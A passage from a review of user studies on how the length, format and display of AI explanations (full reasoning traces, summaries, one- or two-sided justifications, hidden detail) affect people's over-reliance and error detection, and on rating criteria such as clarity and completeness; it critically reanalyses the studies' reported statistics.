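| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Correct judgements overall | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |

The figures for wrong answers are calculated here from the other averages, assuming exactly 30% of answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues confirm that the explanation group was significantly worse at judging wrong answers. This group also accepted nearly all the correct answers, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

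The explanation helped readers decide faster, but it didn't help them compare the answer with the article, which this group could not open. They could only decide whether to believe a second piece of AI writing. The three paragraphs took a little longer to read but contained some of the evidence. In an exploratory analysis, the differences in accuracy came mainly from lists and summaries. The three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts such as a location.

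The instructions probably increased the effect. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants who believed this had a good reason to trust the explanation. In fact, the researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, although its explanation sometimes identified a wrong answer as wrong.

Explanations may be safer when readers can see the evidence beside them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants' comments suggest they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

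### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Explanations sometimes help people accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found this with logic questions from the LSAT, an admission test for law schools. They divided 80 university students into four groups of 20. Each student answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six and wrong on four. The students earned money for each correct answer.

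The researchers measured recovery, which is how often a student chose the correct option when the AI had chosen a wrong one.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement when AI is right | Recovery when AI is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

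Students with AI explanations were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. This is a problem for Fok and Weld, who classified the written rationales in an earlier study of logical reasoning as explanations that people could not use to verify an answer. But the result may still fit their theory, because the prompt asked ChatGPT for one or two sentences on every option, describing its content and how it related to the argument. A student could therefore compare the options, much as someone with all three paths through a maze could compare the exits.

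Each group had only 80 opportunities to correct an AI error. Students with AI explanations corrected 38, compared with 22 for students who saw only the answer, so even with explanations, students missed more than half of the errors. Cohen and colleagues report that recovery differed significantly among the four groups (p < .001), but they give the same test statistic for overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. They report a direct comparison between the AI explanation and the answer alone only for accuracy, where the difference was clear (p < .001).

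The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose one of eight panels to complete a pattern of shapes. In an experiment with 100 students, those working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI help solved 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences among the four. The recovery rate was lowest for students with written explanations (16.2%) and highest for those who saw the AI's probabilities (37.5%). The overall difference in recovery narrowly missed significance (p = .055), so the experiment doesn't establish that written explanations made recovery worse.

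The puzzle explanations were three or four lines of reasoning for a single chosen answer. Readers had to translate words into shapes and positions, much like following written directions through a maze. That could explain why these explanations helped less than those for the logic questions, but the experiments differed in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from Anthropic, wrote the puzzle explanations. The groups also saw different selections of puzzles, because the researchers chose each group's puzzles so that the AI would be right on six out of ten. A student who rejected a wrong answer to a puzzle had seven panels left to choose from, compared with three options on a logic question.

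A smaller experiment with 27 students measured the effects of the answer and the explanation separately. Students first solved a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer, then stayed about the same at 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

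### Explanations with nothing to check

Some verdicts concern matters that no explanation can settle. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a table of facts either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters of them also saw a narrative explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. For the extreme style, the researchers asked the model to use "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The three kinds of explanation had similar average lengths, so the study mainly compared styles.

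In one neutral explanation, the model predicted that a 17-year-old would pass because the student had never failed a class, was rarely absent and wanted to go to university. The reader could already see these facts in the table, and they make a pass more likely but don't prove it. Both the account based on the effort of checking and Fok and Weld's theory predict that such text will not help the reader catch a wrong verdict.

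The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy (p = .44). People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, although only the neutral version differed significantly from the prediction alone (p = .03). The extreme version had a weaker effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, agreement rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for correct ones. People took longer to decide after reading the extreme version, even though the timer started only when the whole text had appeared.

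Of the 80 people in each condition, 24 outperformed the AI with the prediction alone, 25 with neutral explanations, 18 with persuasive ones and 19 with extreme ones. The differences are not statistically significant, but there is no sign that a stronger argument improves decisions.

### Rewriting an explanation or adding evidence

Rewriting an explanation should not help much if it lacks the information needed for a check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, mainly by having language models judge whether answers were correct. Their score averages the judges' accuracy over four groups, made by splitting both right and wrong answers into those that were easy to judge without an explanation and those that were hard. Random judgement would score 0.5.

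When a model simplified the explanations and removed redundancy, scores on grade-school maths problems fell by 0.058 to 0.080. On harder maths problems, the changes were small and inconsistent. These results are weak evidence against shorter explanations for people, because people should benefit more than models do from having less repetition to read. The simplified versions may also have lost details that the judges needed.

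Adding information worked better. For maths, a model compared each explanation with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised scores by 0.024 to 0.083. This method didn't work reliably for factual questions, so a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text. That raised scores by 0.026 to 0.086. The improvement is unsurprising when a capable model has already found the errors, but it shows that the original explanations lacked information the judges could use.

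People who can already check an answer may not need an explanation. In a small study, Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths test to judge answers to competition-style problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw an explanation. With an explanation, the language models improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had to respond immediately. Like the small mazes, the problems were probably easy enough for these students that an explanation saved them little work.

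## Showing the full reasoning, a summary or the answer alone

A reasoning model generates a trace before it answers, so product designers have to decide how much of it users will see. They can show the whole trace, a summary of it, or only the answer. They can also have a model write a justification afterwards, without using the trace. These options differ in content as well as length. A trace includes false starts and revisions, which a summary usually leaves out. A justification supports an answer that the model has already given.

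### What the main providers show

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) lists what seven providers displayed in March 2026. Some providers show developers more or less through a programming interface than they show users in their own apps.

| Provider | Example model | Users of the app see | Developers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Summary | Summary |
| Google | Gemini 3 | Summary | Summary |
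| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Summary | Full trace |
| xAI | Grok 3 and 4 | Summary | Neither |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Full trace | Full trace |
| Qwen | Qwen3 and 3.5 | Full trace | Full trace |
| Mistral | Magistral | Full trace | Full trace |

Newer models may display their reasoning differently. Summaries also vary widely in length, and some of Claude's have dozens of steps.

Chen and colleagues describe summaries as a way to spare users from information overload and to avoid leaking sensitive material from the reasoning trace. They object that a summary can remove the context a reader needs to verify the answer.

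In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out how many at-bats a New York Yankees player had in 1977. Early in the trace it gave some statistics and added "but I'm not sure". Later it repeated them as facts, although it had found no new evidence. A summary that kept only the later statement would hide the doubt.

### Five displays of an AI's answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports an experiment that compared these options, with 25 people in each of five groups. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The researchers recruited high-school graduates, expecting that they could follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves.

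Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four correct and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each right judgement. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. The groups saw different texts with the answers:

- One group saw the answer alone.
- A second saw R1's full trace.
- A third saw a summary of the trace, which GPT-4o mini wrote in under 250 words.
- A fourth saw a one-sided justification of up to 250 words by another model, DeepSeek-V3.
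- The last group saw DeepSeek-V3's arguments for and against the answer, with up to 250 words for each side.

One of the problems asks for the value of this integral, which is the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

R1 correctly chose option A, π²/4 − 2. Its trace is several hundred words long and includes more than one check of whether a rule applies. The summary has about 50 words and a few formulas, and it replaces the main calculation with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations".

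The two-sided text describes a specific mistake that would change the answer. If one part of the calculation came out as −1 instead of 1, the result would be π²/4 + 2, which is option B. R1 had not made this mistake, so the text is not evidence against the answer. But readers can see from it which step determines whether the result is option A or option B.

All of the texts leave out a quicker check. A graph shows that the function never rises above 0.55, and the range is about 3.14 wide, so the area must be less than 1.8. Option A is about 0.47, and the other three options are all above 4. A reader could confirm the answer from those two sentences more easily than from the whole trace.

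### What false trust measures

The researchers define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that a reader judged correct:

$$\text{false trust}=\frac{\text{wrong answers judged correct}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}$$

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It differs from the share of wrong answers that a reader accepts, which measures over-reliance directly. Suppose a reader sees 100 correct and 100 wrong answers and accepts half of each. False trust is then 50%. If the reader instead accepts all of the correct answers and still half of the wrong ones, false trust falls to 33%, although the reader catches no more errors.

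False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong, so the figures from this experiment don't apply to a more accurate system. The table gives both measures. The overall figures come from the paper's appendix because those in the main text differ from them by up to 1.3 points and don't quite match the acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Right judgements overall |
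|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

If only one answer in ten had been wrong and people had responded the same way, false trust would have been about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with arguments on both sides.

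### How the results compare with the paper's claims

The researchers write in the paper's introduction that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their results, false trust was highest with the answer alone. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that participants knew too little to judge a bare answer.

They also argue that traces push people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their results don't support this. People who saw the trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Only the one-sided justification raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers.

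The case for two-sided arguments is better, though the paper overstates it. The researchers say only this display led people to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. But the summary group also did both, by smaller margins, and the trace group made just as many right judgements overall. The two-sided group stands out because it accepted the same share of answers as the answer-only group, 57.3%, while accepting more of the correct ones and fewer of the wrong ones. The arguments against the answer therefore didn't just make people more suspicious of everything.

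Most of these differences could be due to chance, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The researchers compared each of the other four groups with the two-sided group, and two of their 12 tests on participants' judgements were significant. Compared with the two-sided group, people with one-sided justifications accepted more wrong answers (p = .017), and people with the answer alone made fewer right judgements overall (p = .032). With 12 tests, one such result could easily occur by chance. When the researchers used a simpler comparison of the percentages, the margin of error for both differences included zero.

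People accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when shown the answer alone and 46.9% when shown arguments on both sides. This difference matters most for catching errors, and it was not significant (p = .156). The experiment gives some reason to avoid one-sided justifications, but it doesn't establish that any of the displays helps people catch more errors than the answer alone does.

### When a trace seems helpful

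After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided justifications, which rated highest, came from DeepSeek-V3, which had played no part in producing the answer.

The published percentages make it possible to work out how many answers people accepted when they did and didn't find the text helpful.

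| | Helpful: correct accepted | Helpful: wrong accepted | Not helpful: correct accepted | Not helpful: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Summary | 55 of 66 (83%) | 44 of 62 (71%) | 11 of 34 (32%) | 7 of 38 (18%) |
| One-sided justification | 66 of 84 (79%) | 49 of 82 (60%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Arguments on both sides | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

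People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, correct or not. Those who found it unhelpful rejected most of the wrong answers and about half of the correct ones. A confusing trace may be a weak sign that the model had difficulty with the question, since 56% of the answers with traces people found unhelpful were wrong, compared with 45% of those with traces they found helpful.

The order of the questions could also explain much of the pattern for traces. Participants rated the text after they had judged the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer may be reluctant to call the reasoning behind it helpful. The order less easily explains why people who found the two-sided arguments helpful could still tell many correct answers from wrong ones.

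The effect may also depend on what readers already know. Among people who thought they might solve a problem with more time, 64.0% of judgements were right with arguments on both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. The answer alone did better among those who said they knew the answer immediately, with 80.0% of judgements right compared with 61.5% for two-sided arguments. Objections to a correct answer could make someone who already knows it doubt it. But very few people claimed to know an answer immediately, and the 61.5% probably represents only 8 judgements out of 13.

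### The format people prefer and the one they can check

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and had GPT-5 answer problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in every format.

In one part of the study, each participant saw a single problem in all six formats. The researchers planted an error in some versions, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted something earlier. Participants had to pick the faulty step or say there was none. At the end of the session, they chose the format they liked best overall.

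| Format | Chosen as favourite | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan followed by a solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

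The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for locating errors. Participants did best with plain step-by-step reasoning, which they also rated the easiest to understand. A plan may look well organized but do little to help the reader check the calculation that follows.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match their performance, because participants considered the series of smaller questions the best format for locating errors yet raised the most false alarms with it. But participants also located 90.5% of the errors in that format, the second-highest share, so their opinion of it was roughly right.

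The false alarms are also weak evidence. Each person judged each format only once, and about half of them were shown a version with an error. The false-alarm rates of 20.8% and 7.7% therefore probably represent about five people out of 24 and two out of 26. The difference in locating errors is much larger, with roughly 21 of 22 people locating the error in plain steps and 12 of 21 in plans.

This study varied structure as well as length. The researchers note that each format used a different prompt, so the wording and level of detail also changed. The errors differed between formats too, because the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats for the general-knowledge problems.

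The problems were probably easy, because the researchers kept only the 27 of 140 candidates that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, and the reasoning for them averaged fewer than four steps. Finding a faulty step in such a short text is also a different task from deciding whether to accept a verdict. The good result for plain steps may not apply to a reasoning model's raw trace, which can be many times longer.

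### How long traces overload readers

Chen and colleagues split 13 raw traces into 2,030 sentences, an average of 156 per trace. Only 1,171 of the sentences contained a checkable claim. The other 42% were remarks such as "Let us consider this approach", which a reader has to get through to find the claims.

To learn what makes traces hard to use, the team surveyed nine people with a lot of experience with reasoning models. Each read a trace that contained errors, tried to find the faulty steps, and described the difficulties. Many complained that traces were too long, repetitive and badly organized. Four said they couldn't follow the path from premises to conclusions, especially where the model had corrected itself or changed direction. The survey shows some of the problems readers can have, but nine people are too few to estimate how common those problems are, and less experienced readers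 might have more trouble.

The nine readers also read traces in different ways. Some began with the model's plan, others looked for the main assumptions and results, and one searched the repetitive passages for errors. A fixed summary would therefore suit some of them better than others, and it would probably remove the repetition that one reader used as a clue to errors.

Even when a reader finds an error in a long trace, it can be hard to tell whether it matters. Models often correct mistakes a few sentences later, in which case the answer may be unaffected, but other mistakes do affect the final answer. In one 97-step trace for an arithmetic problem, the model borrowed from the thousands column but did not reduce the digit there. It later detected some impossible values and adjusted other digits, but the original mistake still affected the final answer.

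Chen and colleagues built an interface called ReasonDiag to make such errors easier to trace. It divides the model's reasoning into sections with short summaries, marks steps that may be wrong, and draws lines from each step to those that depend on it. Readers can open the original text at any point. The 16 people who tried it gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the researchers didn't test whether they found more errors than people reading plain text.

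Readers also need to check the marks. On the 13 traces, the software caught an average of 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. A reader would have to dismiss about two false warnings for every real error. The researchers accept the false warnings because searching a whole trace for a missed error would take much longer.

### Detail on request

A common compromise is to shorten or hide the explanation and let users ask for more, so that people in a hurry can skip the detail and careful readers can still see it. Two experiments tested versions of this idea, with mixed results.

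In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues had 235 people visit the website of a fictional insurance company, where an AI system recommended a car insurance contract. The explanation was either 53 or 398 words long. The short version listed the main factors behind the recommendation, such as local traffic and phone use while driving. The long version also described how the system calculated the risk. In half of the conditions, the text appeared automatically. In the others, people had to click a button labelled "Read the explanation" to see it.

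Participants then rated how well they understood the system, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | 53 words | 398 words |
|---|---|---|
| Shown automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
| Behind a button | 3.64 | 3.59 |

The long text raised ratings when it appeared automatically but made almost no difference when people had to ask for it. The researchers had expected the short text to do better because long explanations can overwhelm people. In an earlier experiment with 249 people, a 120-word text about a health plan also did better than a 55-word one.

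Nizette and colleagues suggest that managing the information themselves added to people's mental load. A simpler possibility is that many people never pressed the button to open the explanation. Its length couldn't have helped them, so the two versions would receive similar ratings. The researchers don't report how many people opened it, so both accounts remain possible.

They recommend "read more" buttons that give access to extra information, but neither version of the website had one. The website's button hid the whole explanation, so people who didn't press it saw no reasons. Showing the 53 words to everyone and putting the other 345 behind a button might have worked better. The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the recommendation, but the experiment didn't test their understanding. It also included no recommendations that were known to be wrong.

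### Explanations on a very small screen

Space is scarcest on devices such as smartwatches. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) asked 44 people to watch short first-person videos of daily activities and imagine they were doing the activities themselves. After each video, an AI assistant on a simulated watch recommended an action, such as opening a playlist for a run, and participants accepted or dismissed the recommendation.

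Each participant tried four displays. One had no explanation, and another had a scrollable paragraph. A third reduced the explanation to four short entries with icons for the person's goal, activity, location and the object they were using. The fourth showed the same entries automatically only when the system had low confidence in its recommendation, and otherwise people had to tap to see them.

Compared with no explanation, the paragraph slowed people down more than twice as much as the four entries did. Participants found the entries less effort to read but somewhat less satisfying. When the entries were always visible, the share of recommendations people accepted was about 7 percentage points higher than with no explanation, and about 6 points higher than when the entries were sometimes hidden.

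The interviews show why detail on request is hard to get right. Of the 44 participants, 28 wanted more control over the length of explanations, but 30 disliked the extra effort of the partly hidden version, and one called the additional tap "an unnecessary step". At least 14 people must have held both views. They may have wanted to choose a length once, in the settings, instead of for every recommendation.

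Higher acceptance isn't necessarily an improvement. The researchers deliberately chose half of the recommendations from those in which the system had low confidence, and human raters in an earlier check had judged such recommendations much less likely to be right. Wang and colleagues warn that the added trust may come from the simplicity of the icons rather than from understanding. They don't report acceptance separately for good and bad recommendations, so it's unclear whether people accepted more of the bad ones.

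### Do people open the detail when the verdict is wrong?

Hidden detail can help a reader catch an error only if the reader opens it when the verdict is wrong. Neither experiment shows whether readers do this, because neither reports how often people opened the explanation. The closest evidence is from Kim and colleagues' study, in which participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could.

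Suppose readers catch 30 of 100 wrong verdicts when they see only a summary, and would catch 60 if they also read the full reasoning, which is one tap away. If they open the reasoning for a quarter of the wrong verdicts, they catch about 38, so most of the benefit is lost. They could catch more if they opened it mainly when something seemed wrong, but a fluent summary of a wrong answer may give them no reason for suspicion. Even readers who open the reasoning may miss the error. In the experiment with exam problems, participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers when the trace was in front of them.

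The partly hidden display on the simulated watch does not depend on readers being suspicious enough to open the explanation, because the system opens it automatically when its confidence is low. This requires a confidence score that reflects how likely the recommendation is to be right. Wang and colleagues compared two scores with human raters' estimates of correctness for 27 recommendations. The model's stated confidence had no clear relationship with those estimates (a correlation of 0.17). A score that combined stated confidence with the similarity of the model's answers across several runs of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.56.

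Even with the better score, the system would sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. In those cases, the explanation would stay hidden unless the reader opened it.

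## Clarity, relevance, accuracy and completeness as separate ratings

Designers often choose between displays like these by asking people to rate them, because ratings are much easier to collect than evidence of how well readers catch wrong verdicts. But an explanation can be good in some ways and bad in others, so many researchers ask for a separate rating of each quality instead of one overall rating. Clarity, relevance, accuracy and completeness are among the qualities most commonly rated.

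### What each criterion asks

| Criterion | Question | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How easily can a reader understand the explanation? | The explanation |
| Relevance | Does what it says bear on the verdict? | The claim and the verdict |
| Accuracy | Are its statements true? | Knowledge of the facts, or a way to look them up |
| Completeness | How much of what bears on the verdict does it include? | Knowledge of what it should include |

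Any reader can judge clarity, although a doctor and a patient may give the same paragraph different scores. Most readers can also judge relevance once they have seen the claim and the verdict. Accuracy and completeness are harder to judge, because someone who doesn't know the facts can only report an impression.

*Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) defines correctness as factual accuracy, "or perceived correctness if domain knowledge is lacking". Those are different measurements, and the score doesn't show which one a participant used. For each of 58 user reviews of the Spotify app, the 14 participants chose between an explanation by ChatGPT and one by professional engineers, and gave their reasons. They often cited correctness, but they weren't required to know how Spotify works internally,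 and the engineers had not developed the app.

The participants chose the engineers' text 447 times and ChatGPT's 365 times. They agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two tables give different counts of the reasons for their choices, but in both, people cited the level of detail less often than correctness, relevance or clarity. The study therefore gives little sign that short explanations were a major concern, though it measured preference and not reliance.

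### Four rationales for one verdict

A constructed example shows how the four criteria can come apart. An AI system checks the claim that an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. Its verdict is "false", which is correct. It could support this verdict with any of these rationales:

- Rationale A: The wall is far too narrow to see from that distance.
- Rationale B: The wall is wide enough to see from the Moon, but its colour hides it. Its builders used a dark green stone that matches the surrounding forest. The stone and the trees reflect the same amount of sunlight, so an astronaut would see no edge between them. The wall would stand out only if someone painted it white.
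- Rationale C: The Great Wall is a series of walls that Chinese states and dynasties built over about two thousand years. The best-preserved sections date from the Ming dynasty.
- Rationale D: Given a mean Earth–Moon separation of c. 384,000 km and a minimum angle of resolution of c. 1 arcminute (0.00029 rad), the threshold transverse extent for unaided detection is c. 110 km, versus c. 10 m for the structure, a deficit of four orders of magnitude for which longitudinal extent cannot compensate.

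Rationale A is clear, relevant and true, but it gives no figures to check. B is the longest and is easy to read, but its explanation is false. C is true but has nothing to do with whether anyone can see the wall. D gives the whole argument, but in language that few people would want to read. The argument is that the eye can't make out anything narrower than about 110 km at that distance, the wall is about 10 metres wide, and its length doesn't make up for its narrowness.

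Someone who knows the facts might score the rationales like this, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

| Rationale | Clarity | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A and D have the same average, but A needs more information and D needs plainer words. B and C also tie, although B would leave a reader with false beliefs about the wall and C would only waste their time. Using the lowest score instead of the average wouldn't distinguish them either, because each one's lowest score is 1.

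A rater who knew nothing about the wall might give B full marks on everything, making it the best of the four. B would seem complete because the false story about green stone would settle the question if it were true. A rater who misses a factual error can therefore misjudge completeness too.

### Splitting "informativeness" into three questions

Earlier studies often used a single question to measure how informative an explanation was. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, considered this too coarse for analysing errors. They asked separately whether the explanation adds anything new, whether the new material is relevant to justifying the answer, and whether there is enough of it. An explanation that just repeats the question with the answer filled in may be true but adds no new information.

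The researchers collected 1,250 explanations. Some explained answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and others explained judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote 500 of them, and paid workers wrote the rest, which came from three existing collections. Three people on Mechanical Turk rated each explanation.

Raters first saw the explanation on its own and said whether it was true and grammatical. They could also say they needed more information to judge its truth, as they probably would for rationale A, which doesn't specify the wall or the distance. They then saw the question and its correct answer, and rated the explanation for new information, relevance and amount of information. In a separate round, raters said whether the explanation was acceptable overall.

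These judgements were difficult even for people who had read the instructions. Each of the 17 people who took the first version of a qualifying test matched between 5 and 14 of the researchers' 18 answers.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is how much raters of the same explanation disagree, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all the ratings at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

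Alpha can be low even when raters almost always give the same answer. Suppose two people judge the grammar of 100 explanations, and each marks a different one as ungrammatical. They agree on 98 of the 100, but randomly shuffled ratings would agree about as often, so alpha is just below zero.

The table shows agreement for two sets of explanations of the everyday questions, one from GPT-3 and one from a collection called ECQA. The last column shows how strongly each rating correlated with acceptability across all 1,250 explanations.

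| Question | Agreement, GPT-3 | Agreement, ECQA | Correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it grammatical? | −0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Can its truth be judged on its own? | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Is the new information relevant? | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Is it true? | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| How much information does it give? | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Does it add anything new? | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
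| Is it acceptable? | 0.28 | 0.04 | – |

The −0.01 for GPT-3's grammar is like the case above, because raters considered nearly all of its explanations grammatical. The 0.04 for the acceptability of the ECQA explanations shows real disagreement, since raters accepted only slightly more than half of them.

Acceptability correlated more strongly with grammar than with truth, but all of the correlations were weak. Part of the link with grammar may come from CoS-E, another of the collections, whose explanations were often ungrammatical and, for whatever reason, rarely acceptable. Disagreement between raters weakens correlations. The correlation for amount is also hard to interpret because raters chose between "not enough", "enough" and "too much". The best answer was in the middle, but a correlation treats "too much" as the highest score.

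Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that the right amount of information depends on what the rater can see. ECQA's explanations cover why the other options are wrong as well as why the answer is right. Because the researchers hid the other options, this material could look unnecessary, and raters often said the explanations contained too much information. Someone choosing between the options might have wanted that material.

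### Rating 3,500 explanations on eight aspects

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings on a larger scale, for 3,500 explanations that accompanied multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. People wrote some of the explanations and GPT-3.5 wrote the others. The researchers selected 28 raters from about 700 applicants. Each explanation received ratings on eight aspects from five of these raters, for a total of 140,000 ratings.

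The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict the overall rating from the other seven. The last column shows how much each aspect contributed to its predictions.

| Aspect | Possible answers | Agreement (alpha) | Contribution to overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer it supports | One of the options, or none | 0.87 | 2% |
| Contrasts the options | Yes, no | 0.78 | 4% |
| Related to the question and answers | Yes, no | 0.66 | 0% |
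| New information | None, some, sufficient, ample | 0.44 | 58% |
| Unnecessary information | Yes, no | 0.43 | 9% |
| Factual | Yes, no, not applicable | 0.40 | 20% |
| Well written | Yes, no | 0.37 | 7% |
| Overall quality | 1 to 5 stars | 0.61 | – |

Raters agreed most on which answer an explanation supports and whether it contrasts the options, both of which they could check in the text. They agreed least on whether it was well written, although judging that requires no special knowledge. That question combined coherence, grammar and fluency, so raters could disagree by weighting them differently.

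New information contributed most to the overall rating in the study by Brassard and colleagues, but it had almost no relationship with acceptability in the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues. The difference may come from the wording of the questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether an explanation contained anything new, so an irrelevant fact could earn a "yes". Brassard and colleagues asked how much new information supported the answer, with "sufficient" as one of the choices, so their question combined novelty, relevance and adequacy.

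People may still care about relevance despite the 0% for relatedness. Most raters considered 93% of the explanations related, so this question could explain few of the differences in quality. The wording was also lenient. A rater could call Rationale C related to the claim because it is about the Great Wall, while recognizing that it doesn't justify the verdict.

Brassard and colleagues also tested whether language models could rate explanations. The best of the four, GPT-4o, had an average correlation of 0.72 with the majority of human raters. It was much better at judging whether an explanation contrasted the options (0.90) than whether it included unnecessary information (0.46). The researchers advise against replacing human raters entirely. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

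### Ratings of explanations for wrong verdicts

If wrong verdicts tend to have less clear or complete explanations, these ratings could help identify them. *Fact-Checking with Contextual Narratives* (Dey, Awan and colleagues, 2025) provides data to test this. Its system, CRAVE, collects evidence about a social media post, groups it into competing accounts, and uses a language model to give a verdict with an explanation.

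The researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk to score explanations 1, 3 or 5 on clarity (how easy the explanation was to understand) and comprehensiveness (how far it used key facts to justify the verdict). They showed raters the verdict and the retrieved facts but didn't tell them whether the verdict was correct. The analysis included the 39 of 56 raters who had spent more than a minute on the task and had good approval records. A language model also rated the explanations.

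| | Verdict correct | Verdict incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, people | 3.65 | 3.60 |
| Comprehensiveness, people | 3.53 | 3.54 |
| Clarity, language model | 3.28 | 2.99 |
| Comprehensiveness, language model | 3.22 | 2.72 |

Dey and colleagues write that explanations of correct verdicts generally received higher clarity scores. This is true of the language model's ratings, but the difference in people's ratings is only 0.05. With about 1,600 ratings, the margin of error is at least 0.14, so people's scores don't indicate which verdicts were wrong.

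The raters may still have answered both questions well, since nobody asked them whether the explanations were accurate. An explanation can be easy to understand and still support a wrong verdict, such as one saying that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon because it is thousands of kilometres long. It can also include every key fact in the retrieved evidence and still be misleading if that evidence is misleading.

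A second part of the study used a single question instead of separate ratings. Ten workers chose whether CRAVE's explanation or a note by users of the social network X was more intuitive, clear and concise and better supported the true answer. They chose CRAVE's explanation 57.7% of the time, but the result doesn't show which of these qualities influenced their choices.

### Experts rating medical explanations

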